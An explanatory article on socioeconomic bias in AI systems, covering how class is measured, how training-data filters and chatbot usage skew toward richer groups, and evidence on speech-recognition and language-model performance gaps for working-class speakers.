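# Socioeconomic bias in AI systems

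## What does socioeconomic bias in an AI system mean?

Socioeconomic bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a systematic and unjustified difference in how the system works for people, treats them or portrays them, according to their economic and social position. Examples would be speech recognition that makes more errors transcribing cleaners than lawyers, or a tenant-screening program that gives applicants lower scores for coming from a poor district. Most research on AI bias concerns gender and race. Class has been studied much less, partly because economic position is hard to define and measure.

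### Status and class

Socioeconomic status (SES) is a person's economic and social position, which researchers usually measure by income, wealth, education and occupation. *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025), a survey of how 1,000 people in Britain and the United States use chatbots, points out that these factors are often not enough to determine a person's SES.

Social class is more lasting than socioeconomic status (SES) and includes upbringing and culture as well as money. A miner's daughter who qualifies as a solicitor can change her SES within a few years, but her accent and sense of belonging may stay working-class for life. A credit model would use her salary and a speech recogniser her accent, so the two systems could treat her quite differently. Many papers still use the two terms interchangeably and measure class through SES. The division into upper, middle and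 lower class is also Western. *Impoverished Language Technology* (Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy, 2024) lists clans and the Indian caste system among the alternatives.

Income is the most direct measure of what a person can buy. Education gives access to better-paid and more prestigious work, and occupation carries prestige of its own; the official British classification sorts people by job and employment status alone. An outsider could in principle check all of these, whereas the MacArthur ladder measures where people think they stand. The version in SPARQTools' *MacArthur Scale of Subjective Social Status* (2022) has ten rungs. At the top are the people with "the most money, the most education, and the most respected jobs", and at the bottom those with the least of each, or with no job. Respondents mark an X on their own rung, which gives a score from 1 to 10. On a second ladder, they mark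 their standing in their community, deciding for themselves what "community" means. Bassignana and colleagues counted rungs 1 to 3 as lower class, 4 to 7 as middle and 8 to 10 as upper. So many people in their first round chose the middle that they had to recruit specially from the two ends.

The Great British Class Survey, which the BBC ran in 2011, was meant to capture more of this at once. In *A New Model of Social Class?*, Savage, Devine and colleagues (2013) combined its 161,400 web responses with face-to-face interviews of a nationally representative sample of 1,026 people. The questions covered three kinds of "capital", a scheme from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Economic capital meant household income, savings and house value, social capital meant which of 37 occupations people had acquaintances in, and cultural capital meant tastes and pastimes, from theatre to video games.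 The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar scores without fixing the boundaries in advance, and found that seven clusters fitted best.

| Class | Share of population | Household income | Savings | House value | Occupations known (of 34 scored) | Graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 6% | £89,082 | £142,458 | £325,000 | 16.2 | 56% |
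| Established middle class | 25% | £47,184 | £26,090 | £176,834 | 17.0 | 43% |
| Technical middle class | 6% | £37,428 | £65,844 | £163,362 | 3.6 | 26% |
| New affluent workers | 15% | £29,252 | £4,918 | £128,639 | 16.9 | 11% |
| Traditional working class | 14% | £13,305 | £9,500 | £127,174 | 9.8 | 11% |
| Emergent service workers | 19% | £21,048 | £1,138 | £17,968 | 14.8 | 19% |
| Precariat | 15% | £8,253 | £793 | £26,948 | 6.7 | 3% |

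The averages in the table show how easily one person can rank high on one measure and low on another. Emergent service workers, a young group with many bar staff, chefs and care workers, have over 50% more income than the traditional working class and are more likely to have a degree. But they have about an eighth of the savings and a seventh of the housing wealth, so which group is poorer depends on the measure. The technical middle class has two and a half times the savings of the established middle class, yet its members know people in fewer occupations than members of the precariat do.

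The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports studies from a range of countries in which where people placed themselves on the social ladder did not match their objective position. Wealth may explain some of the mismatch at the top. Andersson (2018) found signs that a high net worth leads some people to choose the highest rung even though they have less education, income or job prestige than people just below. Two studies of "low-SES users" may therefore be about rather different people.

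The British survey's web respondents were also unrepresentative of the population. Traditional professionals made up 17.9% of the web respondents but 4.8% of the national sample, while routine workers made up 3.2% and 14.5%. The precariat, 15% of the population, supplied under 1% of the web responses. Reweighting could not fix this, because the routine workers who did answer had more cultural and social capital than routine workers in general. AI datasets built from whoever turns up online have the same problem.

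### How developers train a model

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical settings that a computer has adjusted using examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. These examples, called training data, may be web pages, photographs, recordings or loan records. Developers collect them and usually filter them. For text and images, they often use a quality filter, a program that decides which items are good enough to keep. During training, the model makes a prediction, such as the next word of a sentence or whether a borrower repaid. The computer repeatedly compares such predictions with the actual result and adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error. A large language model (LLM), the kind behind chatbots, is trained this way on very large amounts of text.

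Chatbots then go through post-training, in which people or other models rate sample answers and developers train the model further to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. A simple credit-scoring model doesn't go through this stage.

Socioeconomic status can bias an AI system through who is missing from the collected data, what the filter discards, or whose taste the ratings reflect. Even in published research, it is hard to trace whose taste that is. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 tasks, from 1,603 papers, in which people labelled or rated language. (NLP is natural language processing, the computer science of human language.) The papers described how they had recruited the raters for 90.4% of tasks, but gave the raters' language proficiency for only 24%. For socially sensitive tasks, the audit recommends reporting background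 traits and names age, gender, nation of residence, nation of origin and political orientation, but not income or class.

A model can also respond to income that isn't in its data through a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another, as a postcode does for income. Social scientists use proxies too. In the 1960s the linguist William Labov asked clerks in New York department stores for goods on the fourth floor and counted how often they dropped the *r*, using the store's prestige as a proxy for the clerk's status. Cercas Curry and colleagues recount that clerks in higher-status stores dropped fewer *r*s. A model with enough recordings could do the reverse and infer class from speech.

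Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, a review of 189 papers on AI bias, quote a formal definition of proxy bias, in which a personal trait affects an outcome through another variable, the proxy. For example, income affects where someone lives, which in turn affects the score an AI system gives them. Income still affects the score in this way after developers delete the income column from the data. Developers can also use a proxy for the thing they want to predict, such as medical spending in place of illness.

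### Performance gaps, differential treatment and stereotyped description

A performance gap is a difference in how accurately a system works for different groups. A phone's dictation feature might transcribe a barrister's message almost perfectly but garble a scaffolder's, even if nobody has made a judgement about the scaffolder. *Classist Tools*, a study of 95,000 lines of film and television-style dialogue, found such gaps by speakers' class in speech recognition, grammar correction and language modelling.

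Differential treatment occurs when changing only a person's apparent socioeconomic status changes a system's answer or decision. Suppose two tenants ask a chatbot for help with the same letter about a broken boiler, and the one who mentions being on housing benefit gets a shorter, less assertive draft.

The standard test for this is a counterfactual audit, which changes one trait of a person, keeps the rest of the input fixed and compares the outputs. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) applies this test to emergency medicine. The researchers gave a model a written patient case and recorded its rating on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale of urgency. They then added one phrase, such as one about the patient's finances or access to care, and ran the model again. Their prompt told the model to use only clinical severity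 and to ignore insurance, housing and similar facts, so any shift in the rating pointed to the added phrase. They also turned off randomness in the model's output, which could have produced differences by itself.

Careful auditors also check whether other details of presentation, such as the order of options, affect a model's choices. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested twelve models that choose from a list and found that reordering the options changed between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model. Without this check, an auditor could mistake an effect of option order for an effect of class.

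Stereotyped description is the portrayal of a group through stock traits. For example, a user asks an AI system for a short story about a family on welfare, and it writes one in which the father drinks and the son steals. Material for such stories is plentiful online. In *Tackling Social Bias against the Poor*, Curto, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,816 English tweets about poor people and judged that 29% expressed the writer's own hostility to them, often by portraying homeless people as addicts and criminals. The researchers chose topics where they expected hostility, so the figure does not estimate the rate for the platform as a whole.

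Models can also caricature how people write. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026), Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues had four models continue real Reddit posts. When the prompt stated the writer's status, all four exaggerated a real difference in word length, using shorter words than actual lower-status writers and longer words than actual upper-status ones. Class stereotypes also overlap with racial ones. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, assigned lower-class status to a Black person in 12% of its responses, to a White person in 4%, and to people of other groups in none.

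Researchers call it allocative harm when a system withholds resources or opportunities from people because of who they are, and representational harm when it depicts them unfairly. A biased loan decision is allocative, and the story about the thieving son is representational. Poor dictation is harder to classify. Ghosh and Wilson cite a scheme that counts unequal quality of service as representational harm, but a scaffolder who loses a job over a garbled message has suffered a material loss.

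### When a difference is fair

Some differences in output are justified. Ghosh and Wilson give the example of a model that puts older adults ahead of younger ones for flu shots, which is appropriate because older people face a greater risk.

Income works similarly in lending. Two people might each want a loan with repayments of £600 a month, one with monthly take-home pay of £4,000 and the other with £1,100. A lender who refuses the second is responding to that person's ability to repay, and approval might do the borrower real damage. If both had the same pay, debts and payment history, but one got a lower score for living in a poorer postcode, the decision would be much harder to defend. The lender could say, perhaps truthfully, that the postcode improves the forecast, but the applicant could object that the lender is penalising her for her neighbours' defaults. They disagree about whether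 predictive value is a good enough reason to lower her score. More data will not settle that question, and the mathematical formulas for fairness presuppose an answer to it.

In medicine, a patient's housing is irrelevant to how urgent their chest pain is, but it matters when deciding whether to send them home with equipment that needs a power socket. Ignoring poverty altogether can therefore be a mistake too, because the relevance of a person's circumstances depends on the decision.

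This legitimate role helps explain why researchers have been slow to treat wealth as a protected trait, like race or sex. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 142 papers on fairness in machine learning and the 36 datasets they used. Socioeconomic details were fairly often available, but researchers seldom treated them as protected. Wealth tends to appear as an ordinary input, as in credit scoring, or as the outcome to predict, as in the field's most popular task, predicting people's income from a dataset called Adult. Simson and colleagues add that people tend to attribute wealth and poverty to individual merit, which they think discourages researchers from even measuring socioeconomic bias.

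### How little research there is

The best-known count comes from Cercas Curry and colleagues, who searched titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-technology papers, for terms such as "social class", "caste", "income" and "blue collar". They found 78 papers. Many mentioned class only in passing, and removing those left 20 (their table lists 21). Four of these dealt with low- and middle-income countries without modelling language directly, and three collected data on status but did not use it. The rest related language to status, mostly through income or education, though one inferred status from restaurant prices. Only five referred explicitly to a class system, with two or three levels, and none of the five used objective measures of class. The search covered only one archive, so it missed work published elsewhere.

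Nobody appears to have repeated that count. *NLP for Social Good* (2025), a later survey, still relies on the figure of 20 and calls the literature on poverty and class "rather limited". The figure must be out of date, because many studies of class and language models have appeared since. There is better evidence that class is studied less than other traits. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers from four leading venues over ten years. Of these, 79.9% studied gender, 30.2% race or ethnicity, 20.6% age, 19.1% religion and 13.2% nationality. Class is not among the main categories they list, although they mention two papers on caste. In *SocioEval* (2026), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues describe socioeconomic bias as "significantly underexplored", and in November 2026 Mozo Quesada and colleagues still called socioeconomic status the least audited trait in bias benchmarks that ask questions about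 people.

Researchers study gender more often than SES partly because it is more convenient. Large datasets with gender labels already exist, and several papers in Ghosh and Wilson's review gave that as their reason for studying gender. A researcher can record gender with one question, but measuring SES properly takes at least four, according to Cercas Curry and colleagues. In many countries it is also impolite to ask people what they earn.

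## Why are lower-income people underrepresented in training data?

Web pages do not record what their authors earn, so nobody can count how many of the words in a training set came from poorer people. The evidence for underrepresentation is therefore indirect, and some of it is much stronger than the rest. Researchers have measured how quality filters score writing from richer and poorer places, and how many people at each income level use chatbots. For Wikipedia, books and news, researchers mostly infer the writers' class from studies of editors, publishers and newsrooms.

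### Who writes the text

LLM developers have long treated a few sources as examples of good writing. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examines who produces them. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but a small number of people write most of it, and its editors are less likely to come from rural areas. Popular American and British authors are the most common in Books3, a large collection of copyrighted e-books. For GPT-2, a 2019 model, OpenAI gathered web pages linked in posts on the forum Reddit that had at least three upvotes. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. The pages came largely from big publishers. In an open copy of the dataset, 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top.

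Gururangan and colleagues conclude that these sources favour communities of higher socioeconomic status, but most of the studies they cite are about gender, race or place. Their most direct argument about class is that the financial hardship of starting out in journalism, where the median American salary was $35,950 in 2020, limits who can afford to work in a newsroom. That is plausible, though a reporter with a degree who earns $36,000 is highly educated despite having a low income.

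Image collections have a similar tilt towards richer households, which filtering for English captions can worsen.

### What the GPT-3 filter kept

Most training text now comes from web crawls such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl is far larger than Wikipedia but full of privacy notices, stray code, pornography and abuse. For GPT-3 (2020), OpenAI therefore trained a filter to distinguish trusted sources from ordinary crawled pages, then sampled pages according to the filter's scores.

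Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from its published description. They used 240 million words as examples of high quality, drawn equally from Wikipedia, Books3 and the copy of the Reddit-linked pages, and another 240 million words from a 2019 crawl as the contrast. The filter is a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each word or short phrase and turns the weighted sum into a probability that a text is "high quality". It picked the right category 91.7% of the time on text it had not seen.

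To find out whose writing scored well, the researchers chose American school newspapers, because the articles share a genre and can be traced to a place. They collected 1.95 million articles from schools that used the same website template. They kept only high school articles from 2010–2019 and dropped schools with fewer than 100 articles, which left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools. They used ZIP codes and counties to link each school to census figures. For 968 schools with usable records, they then used a linear regression to estimate how much each factor changed the average score with the others held constant.

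| Factor | Coefficient | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Rural share of the county's population | −0.069 | 14 points more rural: about 1 point lower |
| Share of adults with a degree | 0.059 | 17 points more graduates: about 1 point higher |
| Median home value (log₂) | 0.010 | Each doubling: 1 point higher |
| Number of students (log₂) | 0.006 | Four times as many: about 1 point higher |
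| Public school | 0.015 | 1.5 points above private schools |
| Students per teacher (log₂) | −0.007 | Not significant |
| Magnet school | 0.013 | Not significant |
| Charter school | 0.033 | Not significant |
| Constant | 0.076 | |

Suppose two public high schools are the same size. The median home near the first costs $150,000, and 20% of adults there have a degree. The median home near the second costs $600,000, and 54% of adults there have a degree. The second home price is two doublings of the first, which adds two points (2 × 0.010), and the 34-point difference in education adds another two (0.34 × 0.059), so articles from the richer area would score four points higher on average. If the poorer school's county is also 60% rural and the richer one's is 4%, the gap grows by 3.9 points (0.56 × 0.069) to about eight. With 1,000 students and 16 students per teacher at each school, the equation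 gives one school a score below 30% and the other a score above it, so eight points is a sizeable difference.

In this example, rural location matters as much as wealth and education combined, and not all rural people are poor. Public schools also scored higher than private ones after adjustment for the other factors, which a simple preference for privilege would not produce. All the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools (R² = 0.14).

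Subject matter has a much larger effect. Among 10,000 opinion articles from the same newspapers, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, more than four times the gap between the two imaginary schools. Doubling an article's length raised its score by nine points, and using the first or second person ("I", "we", "you") lowered it by five.

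Gururangan and colleagues found some evidence against the idea that the filter favors richer areas because their schools teach writing better. They ran the filter on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, which examiners had already marked. The filter's scores barely correlated with the examiners' (0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement). The essay question mattered far more: answers about whether advertisements flatter their products scored 67 points above answers to the baseline question. The filter also failed to separate reliable news sites from unreliable ones. It seems to respond mainly to topic and formality. One conjecture is that students in richer areas write more often about national politics, or more formally, which would produce a class gap with no difference in skill.

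The school study also measures the wealth of places rather than individual students, so a poor student and a rich one at the same school count as equally wealthy. It leaves out schools that had no such website, and those in the most expensive areas, because the census figures stop at $1 million.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examined individual authors more directly, using what people write about themselves. The researchers found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, 2.6 million of them by individuals, and extracted these people's stated occupations. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site. Five filters that compare text with a reference collection gave lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations. The relationship was statistically significant but small, and the occupations that lost the most pages were not the poorest. When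 set to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, a GPT-3-style filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 23% of estate agents', probably because such sites consist largely of sales copy.

The choice of filter matters too. One trained on Wikipedia removed 22% of pages from sites about cleaning and repairs when set to remove 10% of pages overall. A set of simple rules about length, repetition and symbols also removed 22% of pages from these sites, but it removed over a quarter of all pages, so these sites lost a smaller share than average. Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's economic output and its websites' scores, but their sample did not include people who cannot afford a website or have no use for one.

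### Filters that score educational value

Many developers now select pages by how much a reader could learn from them. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes the usual method. An LLM scores a sample of pages for educational value, typically from 0 to 5. Running an LLM over a whole web crawl would cost too much, so developers train a much smaller model to imitate its scores. They use the smaller model to score every page and keep those above a cut-off, commonly 3. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used dataset, was built this way.

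Developers use different criteria and cut-offs to filter training text. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring text for its suitability for teaching schoolchildren, then keeping the top 50% in one phase of training and only the top 35% in the next. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes a method that scores text on professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. A clear account of photosynthesis should score well on any of these scales, but a forum post about making a benefit payment last until Friday probably would not, however useful it is to someone in the same position.

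Writing style alone can change whether a filter keeps a document. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had an LLM rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to change the presentation but not the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across the three filters they tested, between 5% and just over 7% of the documents went from a score of 2 or less to passing the cut-off of 3. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas. An author who knows the facts but has had little practice writing encyclopaedic prose is therefore at a disadvantage. Such authors may well have less schooling and lower incomes on average, but the experiment did not look at who had written the documents.

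Nobody appears to have tested an educational filter for class effects. Repeating the school newspaper study with one would be an obvious start. The articles would have to be collected again, since Gururangan and colleagues released only school-level data to protect the young authors.

The nearest modern test is about dialect. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 training collections for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many, but not all, African Americans use. They also ran 16 filters on samples of it and of the English they associate with White Americans, and 13 were more likely to remove the African American Language samples. Texts in African American Language made up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a difference of about 200 times. The collections differ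 in other ways, so filtering may not explain the whole difference. The counts are also rough because a program picked out the texts. Even in the probability band where human readers agreed with the program most often, they found features of the dialect in only 45% of texts.

This evidence concerns race and dialect, and most poor people in Britain or the United States do not speak African American Language, but it does have some bearing on class. Deas and colleagues found that a block list of offensive words changed which grammatical features remained after filtering, and they suggest that the loss may affect working-class or Southern speakers differently. A lack of dialect in training data is one possible cause of the higher error rates for working-class speech. However, two of the three filters that did not disfavour the African American texts used Wikipedia as a model of quality, as GPT-3's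 filter did. A finding about one filter may therefore not hold for another, even if both use the same reference source.

### What developers gain by filtering

Without filters, models would be worse for everybody, including poorer users. *From Data to Device* (2026) compared versions of a small German-language model trained on text of different quality, and the version trained on rejected text did worst. A model trained on the filtered dataset FineWeb-Edu beat models trained on unfiltered text in three tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes an Arabic model, acknowledges that filters discard a small amount of useful text but considers this well worth it because they remove far more low-quality text. A tenant asking how to get a boiler repaired is also better served by a model trained on accurate housing guidance than by one trained on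 thousands of posts in her own style.

These comparisons depend on the tests used, however. FineWeb-Edu did well on MMLU, for example, which comes from academic exams. Deas and colleagues point out that developers choose their data to do well on such benchmarks, which are unlikely to contain African American Language. A developer who picks a filter this way could discard much ordinary writing without lowering the score.

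It is also unclear how selective a filter has to be. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that quality filtering works by removing bad text, and that the text it keeps does not particularly resemble the high-quality examples. If so, developers might get most of the benefit by removing only junk and keeping plain or informal writing. Gao (2021), whom Lucy and colleagues cite, also found that discarding too much text with a GPT-3-style filter made a model worse at some tasks.

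Pages that a filter rejects for their prose are hard to judge. For *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), researchers read the 25 lowest-ranked samples from each of their filters and found them "poorly written or uninformative". But a poorly written page can still be informative. For example, a misspelt post might explain how its author won a benefits appeal.

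### Who rates the answers

Crowdworkers who rate chatbots' answers in post-training may not be well-off graduates. Bassignana and colleagues recruited their respondents through Prolific, which pays people for online tasks, at its recommended rate of £9 an hour. They expect its members to lean towards the middle and lower classes. But Prolific is only one platform, and AI companies may hire quite different people. Raters also follow instructions that somebody else wrote, so a low-paid rater may be applying a professional's idea of a good answer.

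Academic studies often use highly educated raters. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students on a language-technology course check their educational scores, and the three annotators for Deas and colleagues had all studied linguistics. Information about class is harder to find. According to Bassignana and colleagues, several large collections of chatbot conversations contain no information about socioeconomic status, including PRISM, which was created to study how people's feedback differs.

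Hiring more raters from a neglected group would be of limited help, because its members disagree with one another. The three annotators in *Data Caricatures* were all native speakers of African American Language, and they agreed no better than chance on whether a text reinforced stereotypes about speakers of the language.

The original rater for a quality filter is usually an LLM, so any bias it has toward a certain kind of prose can pass into the next model's training data. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had their students score 100 pages using the LLM's instructions, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the LLM's. The researchers chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the typical disagreement may be smaller.

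### Whose conversations developers can collect

Chat logs are another possible source of training data, and this one has good figures on income. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026, weighted to represent the population.

| Family income | Ever use a chatbot | Have heard a lot about chatbots | Have heard nothing |
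|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 41% | 36% | 20% |
| Middle | 49% | 44% | 10% |
| Upper | 66% | 59% | 4% |

If every user contributed one conversation, upper-income adults would appear in the logs 1.6 times as often as lower-income adults, relative to each group's size. Some of this gap may be due to age, since 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those over 64, and the published table does not separate age from income. Lenders similarly lack data on people who have borrowed little and so have "thin" credit files.

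Bassignana and colleagues found that, among people who use chatbots, upper-class respondents used them most often and lower-class respondents least often. They also asked what respondents used chatbots for and requested the last ten prompts each had typed, collecting 6,482 in all. Phone access hardly differed, but daily access to laptops and tablets rose with class. Middle- and upper-class respondents used chatbots more for work and study, and for tasks such as editing, summarising, coding and analysing data. Lower-class respondents used them more for entertainment, brainstorming, general knowledge and conversation.

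Lower-class respondents also wrote longer prompts, averaging 27.0 words, compared with 22.3 for middle-class respondents and 18.4 for upper-class ones. The researchers suggest that a wider vocabulary lets upper-class users be brief, but they found no significant difference in vocabulary diversity between the classes. They also scored the prompts using a list that rates English words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). The average was 2.66 for the lower class, 2.63 for the middle class and 2.57 for the upper class. The upper-class average was significantly lower than the other two, but by less than a tenth of a point.

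The groups differed more in what they asked about. On money, one lower-class respondent asked about "the best way to reduce my debt", while an upper-class one asked "how long should I invest for?" A simple program that guessed the writer's class from the words in a prompt scored 39 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 25 for always guessing the most common class. So the groups write differently on average but overlap a great deal. The paper's abstract also links lower status with writing "hello" and "thank you" to the chatbot, but such expressions appeared in 6.3% of lower-class prompts and 4.3% of upper-class ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

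All of the respondents already do paid tasks online, so the sample probably misses people with the least access to technology. The researchers expect the real gaps to be wider. They acknowledge that some respondents may have used a chatbot to invent the prompts.

A developer who trained a model on such logs would have more examples of cover letters and code than of questions about debt. Bassignana and colleagues think the imbalance extends to testing. A computer can check a sum or compare a summary with a reference text, but it takes human judgement to evaluate the uses that lower-class respondents reported more often. Standard benchmarks may therefore cover richer people's uses better.

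### What other people write about the poor

Poor people do appear in training data, often in other people's descriptions of them. Curto and colleagues built a dataset of English tweets that illustrates some of these descriptions. Its subject is aporophobia, a term the philosopher Adela Cortina coined in the 1990s for the rejection, fear and contempt of poor people. They collected tweets from three months of 2022 containing phrases such as "the poor", "homeless" and "welfare recipients", and used a program to sort a sample of 600,000 into 142 topics. They then labelled tweets from each of 15 topics that seemed relevant to aporophobia, including crime, drug abuse and blame.

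In 29% of the tweets, the writers expressed their own contempt. Another 40% reported or criticised contempt by others, and 32% did neither. The writer's own contempt appeared in about 35% of the North American tweets, 25% of the African ones and 18% of those from South Asia. It was most common in tweets about addiction and mental illness, and about immigrants and refugees. The labels involve a good deal of judgement. Two annotators working separately agreed on 71% of the tweets before discussing the rest.

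Filters are unlikely to catch much of this. According to Curto and colleagues, most such posts don't break the platforms' rules on hate speech. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a comparison of filtering methods, found that quality filters leave most toxic text in place. The GPT-3 filter scored political topics higher and first-person writing lower, so a polished column blaming the poor for their poverty could easily outscore a poor person's own account, though nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

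Even sympathetic writing about poor people can associate them with negative traits. Curto and colleagues group statements such as "most poor people aren't violent" with reports of contempt for the poor, because denying a stereotype also repeats it.

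## Do language and speech systems work worse for working-class speakers?

The New York clerks in William Labov's department-store study all said "fourth floor", so status showed only in how often they pronounced the *r*. A speech recogniser has to turn both pronunciations into the same text, and if most of its training recordings come from people who pronounce the *r*, it will probably make more mistakes with people who don't. Class also affects grammar and vocabulary, which matter for any system that reads or writes.

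There is strong evidence that speech recognisers make more errors for Black Americans than for White Americans. The evidence on class is weaker, and recent tests on real speakers in the United States and India have produced conflicting results.

### Word error rate and perplexity

Researchers usually score a recogniser by its word error rate (WER), which compares its output with a correct transcript:

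WER = (S + D + I) / N

A speech recogniser's word error rate (WER) is the number of words it replaces, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. If a tenant says "the boiler on the fourth floor has broken down again", which is ten words, and the recogniser produces "the boiler on the the fourth flaw has broken again", it has added a "the", replaced "floor" with "flaw" and left out "down", so the WER is 3/10, or 30%. A recogniser that adds many words can have a WER above 100%. Every error counts equally, so leaving out an "um" raises the WER as much as leaving out a "not".

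Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a piece of text. At each word, the model assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next, given the words before it. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a four-word sentence gets the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a model choosing blindly among four equally likely words each time. If the speaker swaps the third word for a piece of local slang with a probability of 1/128, the perplexity doubles to 8. (Real models work with fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.)

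*Classist Tools* cites Gonen and colleagues (2023), who found that models tend to do a task better when the prompt has low perplexity. High perplexity therefore matters, even though text that is hard to predict, such as a good joke, isn't necessarily wrong.

### The test on film and television characters

*Classist Tools* describes itself as the first study of how language systems perform for people of different socioeconomic status. The researchers found no large collection of speech that recorded the speakers' class, and creating one would have raised privacy problems, so they used 19 films and television series. They labelled each by the class, race, gender and region of its main characters.

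The researchers ran three speech recognisers (Wav2Vec2, XLS-R and Whisper-medium) on the soundtracks and used the subtitles as the correct transcripts. In the American series, error rates were lower for higher-class and for white characters, most clearly with Wav2Vec2. The paper charts these rates but doesn't give exact figures.

The paper does give figures for the text tests. The researchers measured the perplexity of the dialogue for three language models (Llama 2, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B). They also ran four grammar correctors on the dialogue and counted the changes each made, called the edit distance. The table shows perplexity for the American series, and edit distance for two of the correctors across the whole collection.

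| Class of characters | Perplexity, Black characters | Perplexity, white characters | Edit distance, CoEdit | Edit distance, Gramformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 328.8 | 275.3 | 1.96 | 2.19 |
| Lower and middle | – | 342.9 | 2.14 | 1.55 |
| Middle | – | 229.3 | 1.79 | 1.65 |
| Middle and upper | 259.7 | 205.6 | 1.94 | 2.09 |
| Upper | – | 302.1 | 1.21 | 0.81 |

The paper concludes that lower status leads to higher perplexity. That holds for the two groups of Black characters but not for the white characters. Among them, the lower and middle group was the hardest to predict, and the upper-class characters were harder to predict than the lower-class ones. Across the whole collection, Llama 2 had almost the same perplexity for lower-class dialogue (189.8) as for upper-class dialogue (190.5).

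All four grammar correctors changed upper-class lines least, but there was no consistent order among the other groups. The researchers also report that the correctors altered lower-class lines more often. But their chart shows the number of altered lines, and the collection contains far more lower-class than upper-class dialogue, so the counts would differ even if the correctors altered the same share of each group's lines.

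One program corrected "I'm off the skag", Scottish slang for having given up heroin, to "I'm off the grid". It also changed "my family are" to "my family is" in a line from *The Crown*, a series about the British royal family. The second change imposes American grammar on upper-class British speech, which is a regional bias rather than a class one.

The choice of programmes makes the class differences hard to interpret. *Arrested Development* is the only American series about upper-class white characters, and it is a comedy full of puns, which would raise its perplexity regardless of its characters' class. The middle-class white group also consists of one series, *Big Little Lies*. *The Sopranos* counts as lower class although its main character is a mafia boss with a large suburban house. *Trailer Park Boys*, the other series about lower-class white characters, is labelled American but is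 set in Canada.

Region and class are even harder to separate in the British and Irish material. The programmes purely about lower-class people are set in Scotland or Northern Ireland, and the one purely about upper-class people is English. A recogniser that made more errors on Scottish accents, regardless of class, would appear to be biased by class.

The researchers couldn't reliably separate the characters' lines, so they calculated one error rate for each whole episode or film. They argue that this would hide class differences rather than create them, because a rich character in a series about poor people blurs the contrast. That seems right about stray characters, but differences in the soundtrack could still create a gap, because a crime drama with shouting and traffic is harder to transcribe than a conversation in a drawing room.

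The study's use of scripted speech is a less serious problem than it may seem, because the researchers chose highly rated programmes and *The Wire* reportedly cast mostly Baltimore natives. But actors may still exaggerate accents, and the study cannot show how large the gap would be in everyday speech.

### Real speakers in the United States and India

In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech recognisers on Fair-Speech, Meta's collection of about 26,470 recordings of Americans reading set sentences aloud. The speakers reported their own socioeconomic status at one of three levels. Since they all read the same sentences, differences in vocabulary can't explain a gap in accuracy between the groups.

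For each speech recogniser, the researchers divided the error rate of the worst-served group by that of the best-served group. For socioeconomic status, this ratio ranged from 1.13 to 2.17. If the best-served group had four wrong words in every hundred, the worst-served would have between 4.5 and 8.7. Affluent speakers generally had the lowest error rates, but for most recognisers the middle group, not the poorest, had the highest. This is evidence that affluent speakers have an advantage, but not that recognition gets steadily worse as status falls.

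The gaps by ethnicity were larger and more consistent, with ratios from 1.58 to 4.04. All nine recognisers had their highest error rate for Black speakers. The most accurate, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.45% of Black speakers' words wrong and 2.79% of White speakers'. Because race and status overlap in the United States, race may explain some of the status gap.

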